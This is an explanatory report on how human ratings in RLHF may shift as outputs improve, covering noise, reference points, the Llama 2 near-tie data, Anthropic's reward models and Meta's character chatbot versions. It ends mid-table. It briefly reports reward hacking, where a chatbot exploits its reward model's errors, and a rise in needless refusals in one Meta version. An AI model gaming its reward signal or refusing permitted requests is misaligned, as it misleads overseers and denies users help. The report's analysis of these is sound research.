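# How human ratings change as the rated outputs improve: weaker response to gains, harsher marks for failures, and noise

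## What the claim says and what is needed to test it

Developers use human ratings to improve many systems that produce text, speech or pictures. People score or compare the outputs, developers adjust the system to score better, and then they collect new ratings to check whether the adjustment worked. For chatbots, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model using a score learned from human judgments. In iterated RLHF, they repeat this process and collect new judgments on each improved model.

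Training on human ratings relies on judges (called raters, annotators, listeners or trainers, depending on the field) responding to quality in roughly the same way throughout. One hypothesis is that after a long run of good outputs, judges notice further gains less, mark the occasional poor output more harshly, and rate less consistently. If so, each rating would provide less useful information in later rounds of training.

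### One round of training

In each round, the current model writes two answers to each prompt in a set, and a judge picks the better one. In this pairwise comparison, the judge often also records how strong the preference is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength of preference and keep only which answer won.

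Next they use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer by giving each one a single score. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. The adjusted chatbot writes the answers for the next batch of comparisons, and the process repeats. In the commercial contracts that Lambert describes, comparisons arrive weekly over about six weeks, and the team hopes to see the chatbot improve by the fourth or fifth week.

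Fresh comparisons matter because a reward model trained on mediocre answers has had few excellent ones to learn from. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. It then used its best chatbots to collect new comparisons. To check that this helped, it trained two chatbots on datasets of equal size, one on about 44,000 early comparisons and the other on an even mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. So ratings of better outputs can still be quite useful for training, at least over the first few rounds.

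In the same experiments, the final reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of comparisons between early outputs, 70% between outputs that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between outputs of the newest chatbots. The researchers took this to mean that good answers are harder to tell apart, but agreement would also fall if the human judges had become less consistent.

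### Three claims in one

The hypothesis has three parts, and each can be true without the others.

The first part of the claim, a weaker response to gains, means that an improvement of a given size raises marks, or the share of comparisons won, by less than it did earlier. To test this, a researcher needs a measure of the improvement's size that does not come from the same judges.

The second part of the claim is that raters mark poor outputs more harshly as outputs improve. The test for this is easier to state, because a researcher can show raters the same poor output before and after a run of good ones.

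The third is more rating noise, meaning variation in ratings that does not come from differences in the outputs. For example, a judge might prefer answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, though neither answer has changed. This noise does not necessarily average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent judges from existing rating data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

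A bored judge may give noisier ratings without becoming harsher, while a judge whose standards have risen may mark everything lower but still distinguish good outputs from better ones as well as before.

### Why a falling win rate proves little

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With a term for noise added, it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)/s))

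Here qA and qB are the qualities of the two outputs as the judge sees them, and s is the noise scale. The better output nearly always wins when s is small, but the choice becomes close to random when s is very large.

Suppose the first update to a chatbot beats its predecessor in 73% of comparisons, which the formula gives for a quality gap of 1 and s = 1. A later update wins only 62%. The improvement may have been half as large (a gap of 0.5 with s = 1), or it may have been just as large but judged twice as noisily (a gap of 1 with s = 2). Both give 62% because the formula depends only on the ratio of gap to noise, so developers cannot separate the two explanations from the win rate alone, however many comparisons they collect. In a simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise had the same effect as halving every quality difference.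 On pairs that the simulated judge had labelled correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy fell to 75%.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, long familiar in the study of consumer and travel choices. Analysts usually fix the noise scale at 1 by convention, which gives no information about the judges, and estimate everything else relative to it. The standard reward model does the same, as a derivation in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. Bierlaire warns students in a course note, *Derivation of the logit model*, that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. If judges do become noisier between rounds, a reward model fitted to the later round alone will make the outputs appear closer in quality.

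Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when judges have limited attention, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two outputs is better grows with the square of the ratio of noise to the quality gap between them. Halving the gap or doubling the noise therefore requires about four times as many comparisons. The remedy depends on which of the two has changed. Developers facing small gaps can look for more varied outputs to compare, but this doesn't help when the noise comes from tired judges.

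Asking judges to repeat their comparisons only partly solves the problem, because self-agreement falls as outputs converge even if the judge hasn't changed. Take a judge with a constant noise scale of 1 who sees each pair twice and answers independently each time. For a pair the judge gets right 90% of the time, the two answers agree in 82% of cases. For a pair with a gap of 0.5, they agree in only 53%. A small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits this picture. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them, but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called one response only slightly better. A rise in self-contradiction is therefore evidence of a changed judge only if the outputs have stayed the same. Researchers can ensure this with anchor items, which are unchanged outputs that judges rate again in every round.

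Even that assumes one noise scale for all comparisons. Xing separates pairs that are hard because they are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a fluent answer with a buried error. Both produce votes near 50–50. If attention drops evenly across all pairs, the learned scores shrink but the ranking stays the same, whereas an uneven drop can make the ranking wrong. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. A beats B in 60% of votes, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%, because the flaw in C is easier to spot beside B. Every majority is correct, yet the fitted scores put B above A. So as outputs become more polished, a reward model could learn the wrong ranking even if no judge becomes harsher or more careless, because some of the remaining flaws are easier to see than others.

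### Reference points and adaptation

The usual explanation for why a run of good outputs would change how a judge rates draws on prospect theory, the account of risky choice in Kahneman and Tversky (1979), *Prospect Theory*. The theory holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In one experiment, a group imagined being given 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing, and 84% took the sure 500. A second group imagined being given 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

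The value curve in this theory is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) named this flattening "diminishing sensitivity", meaning that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The 1979 paper gives the example of room temperature, where it is easier to tell a change of 3 degrees from a change of 6 than a change of 13 from a change of 16.

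Applied to ratings, this seems to support the hypothesis directly. Let the value of a gain be its square root, and let the judge's reference stay at 0. A rise in quality from 1 to 2 is then worth 0.41, and a rise from 9 to 10 only 0.16. (The square root exaggerates. The median curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to the money choices of 25 graduate students is much straighter, and on it the later step loses about a fifth of its value.)

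But the reference need not stay at 0. Before prospect theory, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948) that people judge a stimulus against an adaptation level, the level they experience as neutral. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) summarizes his model as one in which the adaptation level is the average of past stimuli, and the response depends on the distance between the present stimulus and that average. So a judge who has seen many good outputs comes to treat good as normal. If the reference moves up to 9, a rise from 9 to 10 is a gain of 1 from the reference and has a value of 1, so adaptation has made the judge more sensitive to this improvement than when the reference was 0.

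Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with a prisoner who, on arrival, is so miserable that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better than a seven-foot one. Once he has adapted, the extra two feet matter to him. They contrast this with desensitisation, which flattens the whole response curve and so shrinks every difference. "Judges get used to good outputs" could describe either process, but the two have opposite consequences for the first part of the hypothesis.

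A reference that moves too slowly would also weaken the response to gains. In a later model that Frederick and Loewenstein give, the reference closes a fixed fraction of its distance to the latest stimulus in each period. If quality rises by 1 per round and the fraction is one tenth, the reference falls further behind until it trails the newest version by 10 points, and the value of each new step falls from 1 towards 0.16. Most of the drop comes early, with a step worth 0.23 by the seventh round. If the reference catches up fully each round, each step keeps its value of 1. Frederick and Loewenstein report a proposal that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations, which gives some reason to expect the reference to keep up.

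Judges may also take their reference from something other than past outputs, such as their expectations. Kahneman and Tversky allowed for this, noting that people feel an unexpected tax deduction from their pay as a loss. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), whether a language model had met people's expectations predicted how their impression of it changed, but how well they performed their tasks with it did not. A launch announcement could in principle change the reference before a judge has seen any output.

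### Why failures might weigh more

Prospect theory has a third feature, loss aversion, which means that the curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman put the ratio at 2.25 in their sample. For a judge whose reference has risen to 9, an output of quality 8 is now a loss, and with the square-root curve and that ratio it lowers subjective value by 2.25. For a judge whose reference is still 0, slipping from 9 to 8 lowers it by only 0.17. The ratio may not be reliable here, since it comes from choices about money, and Lejarraga and Hertwig write in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* that evidence has accumulated against loss aversion as a fundamental regularity. But the higher reference has the larger effect proportionally, since it would raise the drop from 0.17 to 1 even without loss aversion.

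The first two parts of the hypothesis are in tension, because none of these mechanisms alone produces both a weaker response to gains and harsher marks for failures. If the rater's reference point keeps up with quality, failures are marked more harshly, but gains remain noticeable. If it lags far behind, gains are less noticeable, but a moderately poor output is still above the reference point and seems acceptable. Desensitisation weakens the response to both gains and failures.

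A ceiling on the rating scale would help produce this pattern. A judge who already gives five out of five cannot record a further gain but can still record a failure. If the judge's standard of comparison has also risen, the ratings will show both a weaker response to gains and harsher marks for failures, even if the judge sees the improvements clearly.

### Rival causes

Five causes can produce overlapping symptoms. The table lists the sign to look for when each acts alone, but in real data several may act together.

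| Cause | What changes | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps | Successive outputs differ less | Judges treat old pairs of outputs just as they did before |
| Full scale | Little room remains at the top of the rating form | Marks bunch at the top, while direct comparisons still separate the outputs |
| Moved reference point | The level that a judge treats as neutral | Unchanged outputs lose marks but keep their order |
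| Moved decision criterion | The evidence a judge needs before calling an output a failure | Judges catch more real failures and also condemn more sound outputs |
| Fatigue | The judge's attention | Self-contradiction rises even on old, easy pairs, and falls again after rest |

When a judge adopts a stricter decision criterion, or pass mark, they catch more failures, so the change is easy to mistake for better discriminability. Discriminability is the judge's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones, wherever the pass mark is set.

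Graders can loosen their standards as well as tighten them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people grading language model outputs added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but they also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. Two of them relaxed a rule that all the entities in a response be proper nouns, and accepted responses in which most were.

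### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to follow the same judges through a steadily improving series and measure all three parts of the claim. The closest is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which tracked votes on unchanged language models while the field improved. The same voters became harsher over time, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. This is good evidence that the judges' reference point rises, which the paper explains by Helson's theory. The ranking of the models stayed stable, which counts somewhat against the idea that judges lose the ability to tell outputs apart. But a ranking pooled from many votes can stay the same while individual voters become noisier.

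Other studies measure how people's ratings change with repetition. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled texts for techniques of social influence and later relabelled texts from the first round. Their average time per text fell from 6.56 minutes to 5.86, and they agreed with each other about as much as before. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was modest, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that inconsistency may come from learning, since people who get better at the task will change some of their earlier answers. The texts did not improve between rounds, so the study can show the effects of experience and fatigue but not how a run of good outputs affects ratings.

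*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) has the most useful design of these. The same participants rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers tuned their system to the first wave's ratings before the second. One control idea appeared in both waves. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the change in that idea's rating from the second-wave ratings, so that a general shift in standards would not count as improvement. One repeated idea is not enough to tell whether a participant's ratings became noisier or less sensitive to differences between ideas, and two waves are too few to tell whether any such change levels off.

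## Llama 2-Chat: near-ties grew as the model improved

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports how human comparisons of chatbot answers changed from week to week, which companies seldom publish. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train Llama 2-Chat. Over those batches, judges reported near-ties more often and clear winners less often. The first part of the hypothesis, that judges respond less to gains as answers improve, predicts this, but the same thing would happen if the judges stayed the same and the answers grew more alike.

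### How Meta collected the comparisons

A judge wrote a prompt and read two answers to it from different variants of the chatbot. Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random an answer is, to make the answers more diverse. The judge then had to choose one answer and mark it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The form had no option for a tie, so a judge who saw no difference could indicate this only by using the last label.

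Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used them to produce five successive versions of the chatbot. Like Anthropic, it kept collecting comparisons on the latest versions.

In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues chart the labels by batch. The share of near-ties rises "dramatically over time", while the share of "significantly better" labels drops. They attribute this to better chatbots writing both answers, so that judges often had to pick between two equally good ones.

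This explanation concerns the gap in quality between two answers in the same batch, which need not track the chatbot's progress between batches. Two variants of a much improved chatbot can be almost equal in quality, so near-ties can become more common even when there are large gains between versions. The hypothesis is about those gains. Meta did collect answers from each new version alongside the previous one, to check that nothing had got worse, but the chart doesn't separate these pairs from the others in a batch.

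### What a reward model learns from a near-tie

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. On the helpfulness test set, where guessing would score 50%, its final helpfulness reward model matched the judge's choice on 80.7% of pairs labelled "significantly better", 67.5% of those labelled "better", 60.9% of those labelled "slightly better" and 54.7% of the near-ties.

The way a reward model learns helps explain the last figure. The standard training loss for one comparison is

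loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r the score of the rejected one. Training reduces the loss by pushing r_c up and r_r down, and it pushes equally hard however strongly the judge preferred the chosen answer. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which both answers start with equal scores. If judges name the better answer in 90 of them, 90 pushes go the right way and 10 the wrong way, for a net 80. If the answers are nearly tied in quality and judges name the better one in only 55, the net is 10, so these comparisons cost as much to collect but give an eighth of the guidance.

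However, the 54.7% depends on the reward model's accuracy as well as the judges', so it does not measure how often Meta's judges were right. If judges named the better answer 60% of the time, the reward model identified it 73.5% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would agree on 54.7% of pairs. They would agree just as often if the judges were right 73.5% of the time and the reward model 60%. Touvron and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the judges' subjectivity and their reliance on fine details, and they note that judges also agree with each other less on similar answers.

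### The margin, and what replaced it

A near-tie label does carry some information, namely that the two answers are about equally good, but the standard loss has no place for it. Meta therefore added a margin m, which depends on the label:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

In the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tested, the margin m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the chosen answer already leads by 1 point, the loss with no margin is 0.31, and training pushes the scores apart at 27% of full strength. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13 and the push is 88%. Training therefore continues to separate the scores until a clear winner leads by a wide gap, while the loss for a near-tie is unchanged.

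| Judge's label | No margin | Small margin (size) | Large margin (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% (1) | 80.7% (3) |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% (2/3) | 67.5% (2) |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% (1/3) | 60.5% (1) |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% (0) | 54.3% (0) |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margin raises accuracy by only 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowers it by 0.2 on near-ties. It also pushes scores towards two extremes, which could disrupt later training. Touvron and colleagues still argue that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for improving the chatbot. This is plausible, since picking the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm. If they are right, the most useful comparisons were becoming a smaller share of each batch.

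Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta still used the labels to select training data, keeping only pairs that judges had put in the top two of four grades of preference strength. Lambert notes that other developers commonly leave out preference strength too. In the tests in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain loss consistently did better than the alternatives.

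Under such a filter, judges have to compare more pairs to get each usable comparison as near-ties increase. If half the pairs fall in the bottom two grades, half of the judging goes unused. For Llama 3, Meta took two steps that may help. It made prompts harder as the chatbot improved, and it had judges edit some of the winning answers to produce a third answer that ranked above both. Editing can create a clear difference even when the original two answers were nearly tied.

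Discarding close pairs may also waste useful training data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a set of comparisons into three groups by the gap in rating between the two answers. They drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained a chatbot on them with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller gaps gave worse results. Yet the close pairs did help when the researchers instead trained the chatbot to imitate the preferred answer. A near-tie between two good answers gives little guidance on which is better, but it still provides a good answer to copy. The ratings came from AI models, so the result concerns small gaps and not human inconsistency.

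### Accuracy was still rising

The reward models kept improving despite the near-ties. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy had not levelled off with the data they had, and took this as a sign that more annotation would raise it further. This counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which reward models learn almost nothing from later rounds.

Accuracy could have kept rising just because the batches grew, even if each later comparison was less informative than an earlier one. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the final three batches make up 45% of the total.

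If each new comparison improved the reward model less than the one before, that would not imply that the judges had changed, either. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of points, so the hundred-thousandth comparison adds far less accuracy than the thousandth, even if the same people rate the same kind of output throughout.

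### Smaller gaps or different judges?

Several other things changed at Meta while near-ties were rising. New judges joined, and existing ones became more familiar with the task and worked more efficiently. Meta asked judges to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. The average comparison grew from 547 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to 1,008, and the average answer from 159 to 259, although the number of turns in a conversation stayed at about four.

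Any of these could add near-ties. A new rater may be less sure what counts as better, and a rater who reads twice as much text before each choice may miss differences that would have been obvious in an earlier, shorter exchange. Harder prompts could increase or reduce near-ties, because they make answers more difficult to check but also give one variant more chances to fail where the other succeeds.

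Meta reports no anchor items, so nobody can check whether its judges would still have called an early "significantly better" pair significantly better in week 14. Smaller gaps in quality between the paired answers are still the most likely main cause of the growth in near-ties, because Meta took both answers from variants of an improving chatbot, and this explanation needs no further assumption about the judges. But the labels would look much the same if the judges had also become somewhat less able to see differences.

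Meta's separate evaluation of its finished chatbots somewhat supports the simpler explanation. Three judges rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, on a statistic where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the two chatbots had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better. Judges therefore seem to agree less when outputs are close in quality, even when they aren't comparing improving versions of the same model.

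Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer does not resolve the matter. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of whether the strength of preference stated by some judges predicted another judge's held-out choice in HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that such a test cannot distinguish a larger gap in quality from a gap that is larger only relative to the noise.

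The Llama 2-Chat data provide less evidence about whether judges marked failures more harshly as the model improved. If judges had become much harsher, pairs with one poor answer should have produced more "significantly better" labels, but the share of those labels fell. This is only weak evidence against harsher marking, because poor answers may have become rare enough to hide the effect.

### Anthropic's reward models at high scores

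Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a similar difficulty for reward models. Among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model agreed with the judge less often as the threshold rose. The researchers suggest three reasons: sophisticated answers take more skill to tell apart, the training data held few excellent answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Their data do not separate these effects. They expected diminishing returns from further training once a chatbot scored high enough.

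None of those reasons involves a change in the judges. In a second experiment, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to raise its score on the first reward model, while the second scored it independently. The two scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. The chatbot had begun to exploit the first model's errors, which is called over-optimisation. Drift in the judges over time cannot explain the gap, because both halves came from the same pool of ratings.

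Anthropic gathered 22,000 new comparisons to cover the high-scoring range better. They came from its newest chatbots, which it updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. The researchers worried that training would make each chatbot's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once. The same loss of variety could have contributed to the near-ties at Meta.

The fall in reward model accuracy on newer outputs seems more telling because Anthropic's researchers had already dropped comparisons where the judge was unsure or gave the weakest available preference. Accuracy fell even among pairs where judges said they saw a difference. But Anthropic's pool of judges also changed. The researchers thought that its quality had probably improved, and that people who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more unusual conversations.

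They also mention one result that a changed reference point might explain. When they compared some of their weaker chatbots using Elo scores (a chess-style rating computed from win rates), the scores were closer together than in an earlier experiment with similar chatbots. They thought the main difference between the experiments was how the chatbots generated text. But they added that the judges might have changed, or that the judges' expectations might have risen, since the judges had mostly been using better chatbots before the test. Under prospect theory, if the judges' reference point had risen above all the weaker chatbots, every one of them would register as a loss, and the differences between them would seem smaller because the value curve flattens farther from the reference point. The researchers did not test this idea.

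### The same pair, three days later

If judges are close to guessing on near-ties, they should often reverse themselves when they see the same pair again. Meta's data cannot show whether they do, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small study in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They repeated only 58.6% of their slight preferences. Where they had first called one answer much better, they chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%).

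The difference goes in the expected direction, but the sample is very small. The 95% intervals run from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones. If the two true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur about one time in six. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people.

The study also differs from Meta's in ways that affect the figures. Participants could answer "about the same", so a move from "slightly better" to a tie counts as a change of side. But the researchers used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, and people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

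The figures are rough, but they help assess whether the labels or the reward model are at fault on close pairs. If all slight preferences are equally hard and a judge answers independently each time, someone who repeats the same choice 58.6% of the time picks the better answer about 71% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match 71% of the labels. If the judge is instead certain about some pairs and guesses on the others, a perfect reward model would match only 59%. For strong preferences, the same reasoning implies that a perfect reward model would match between 74% and 85% of the labels. Meta's reward model scored 60.9% on "slightly better" pairs and 80.7% on "significantly better" ones, each within the corresponding range. The people and the task were different, so this is only a hint that inconsistent labels could account for much of the reward model's trouble with close pairs.

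A larger dataset shows how inconsistent ratings can be when there is little to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the two exchanges were identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 pairs as ratings from people with no real preference to report.

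Judges forced to choose between two equally good answers may give the same kind of response, because they have to name a winner even when there isn't one. Developers can seldom measure how often this happens because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

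## Meta's social chatbots: small gains over fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project came after Llama 2-Chat, covered more versions, and tested them with ordinary users as well as paid judges. People talk to the characters for entertainment and company, so Meta mainly aimed to make the replies engaging, and there are few right answers to check them against.

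When judges compared each early version with the one before, the new version won at most 52.5% of the time. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the judges had stopped noticing improvements.

### How Meta produced each version

After releasing a version, Meta samples users' conversations with it, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. Judges read the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging reply. Some work from finished conversations, while others chat with the character and judge the replies at every turn. Judges also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply.

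Meta uses reward models trained on these choices to select good replies for the next chatbot to imitate, and then to train that chatbot further. Candidates that pass offline checks go to a live test, in which Meta gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

### Small steps and a larger total

V1 to V7 date from March to July 2024, before the public launch. To compare two versions, a judge chatted with a character and saw a reply from each version at every turn. Meta randomly chose one of the two replies to continue the conversation, regardless of which one the judge preferred, so that the conversation history would favour neither version. Judges also compared the versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

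| Version | Win rate against previous version | Comparisons needed to detect it | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 51.3% | 11,600 | 38.5% |
| V3 | 50.4% | 122,500 | 37.4% |
| V4 | 50.2% | 490,000 | 39.6% |
| V5 | 52.0% | 4,900 | 44.1% |
| V6 | 51.3% | 11,600 | 44.5% |
| V7 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 46.2% |

Against GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. V3 is the low point of the series, so V2 is a fairer starting point. Comparisons with the previous version nearly hide this progress because the baseline changes with every release. Each figure shows only the latest gain, measured from 50%. GPT-4o is a fixed baseline, so the win rate against it reflects the gains accumulated across versions.

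The Bradley–Terry formula can be used to check whether the two columns are consistent. It turns a win rate p into a quality gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), and these gaps can be added. The gaps for the five steps from V2 to V7 add up to 0.26, so V7 should beat V2 in 56.4% of direct comparisons. That is close to the 57.8% implied by the gap to GPT-4o, which shrank from 0.47 to 0.15.

This agreement is evidence against noise as the only explanation for the rise against GPT-4o, because noise alone would not have put each new version ahead of the last. More careless judging would also have made Meta's chatbots appear to catch up, since they were losing to GPT-4o and noise pulls every win rate towards 50%. But the noise scale would have had to triple to produce the whole rise from V2 to V7.

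### How many comparisons a small gain needs

Nie and colleagues do not report how many human comparisons they collected, so it is hard to tell which of these steps were real. It is easy to calculate how many comparisons they would have needed.

Suppose the new version's true win rate is p and judges make n comparisons. The observed win rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n when p is near one half. A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For this to happen 80% of the time (80% power), p must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Therefore

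p − 0.5 ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, and so n ≈ 1.96/(p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in the result is 1.4 squared and matches the 1.96 standard errors only by coincidence. *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, derives the general version of this formula. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies it to chatbots with 90% power, which raises the constant to 2.63.

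A win rate of 60% therefore takes about 200 comparisons to detect, 52.5% takes about 3,100, and 50.2% takes about 490,000. Developers often collect far fewer. The AI company Cohere used 800 samples per evaluation, judged by about 65 people, according to *Command A* (2025). An evaluation with 800 independent comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 55%. The chance is 29% for V7's 52.5% and about 5% for V4's 50.2%, which is about the same as the test's false positive rate.

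Each of Meta's six steps had a win rate within 2.5 points of 50%. Margins this small are unusual when people compare chatbots from different developers. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, and only six of the pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but Meta's probably weren't, because several came from the same conversation and shared a judge, character and history. If each conversation yields ten judgments with a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and V7 needs about 6,000 comparisons instead of 3,100. An influence shared by all the judgments, such as an instruction that slightly favours one version's style, is worse. Lee shows that with a correlation of ρ across the whole dataset, any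 number of judgments is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of just two in a million, no number of judgments would be enough to detect V4's step. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, but visitors there rarely judge the same prompt.

All six new versions came out ahead of their predecessors. If none had been better, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 64. But the human comparison was one of the checks a candidate faced before release, so candidates that lost were less likely to become numbered versions.

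The test may also have made the differences between versions look smaller than they were. Nie and colleagues found that chatbots strongly imitate the style of earlier turns. The conversation history in these tests mixed replies from both versions, so their replies may have grown more alike as the conversation went on.

### Limits of a fixed comparison

Comparing V7 with V6 through a fixed system such as GPT-4o takes about four times as many comparisons as testing them directly. Each version needs its own set of comparisons with GPT-4o, and the difference between two measured win rates has twice the variance of one. For longer spans, comparing the newest version directly with an old one takes the fewest comparisons. About 320 would be enough to detect V7's 57.8% win rate against V2.

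GPT-4o was a good fixed comparison for this series because it was only moderately better than Meta's chatbots. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a small gain in quality changes the win rate p by p(1 − p) times the gain. This factor is close to its maximum of 0.25 at a win rate of 38% or 46%, but less than 0.05 at 95%. If a chatbot is already far better than its fixed comparison, further gains will therefore barely raise its win rate, which could be mistaken for judges losing interest.

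Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this waste with AI judges. They compared 22 models on 750 prompts, using each in turn as the fixed comparison. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those results didn't show how the others ranked. Using a mid-strength model as the fixed comparison gave better rankings, so developers have to replace it as their own models improve.

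However, replacing the baseline can change the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which also used AI judges, found that rankings depended heavily on which model served as the baseline. Judges sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but C to A, and this happened more often when the models were close in quality. Adding up Meta's small gains between versions assumes that such cycles are rare among human judges.

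Using GPT-4o as a fixed comparison also differs from using an anchor item, because GPT-4o wrote new replies for each conversation and judges did not see the same pair twice. If judges had become stricter about everything, they would have judged both replies more harshly, and the win rate might not have changed.

### A version that refused more and still won

Meta's chatbot got worse in two respects from V4 to V5, which offers one way to look for harsher treatment of failures. Needless refusals on internal conversations rose from 17.0% to 29.0%, and replies that broke the character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%. Meta used an AI judge to count these failures, so the counts do not depend on the human judges. Human judges still preferred V5 to V4 in 52.0% of comparisons, and V5 made the largest single gain against GPT-4o.

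This does not fit well with the idea that judges punish failures heavily after a run of good outputs. But V5 had improved in other ways, with preachy replies falling from 23.4% to 15.9%. The AI judge may also have scored different conversations from the ones people compared. Four rounds had barely moved the win rate, so they may not have amounted to much of a run of good outputs.

### Live tests after launch

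Meta launched the chatbot publicly in July 2024 and released eight more versions by the following spring. It tested each on randomly chosen users for seven days and reported the change relative to the existing version. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the chatbot, and engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The table shows both with 95% intervals. It also shows how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's on prompts from users and from Meta's internal testers.

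| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
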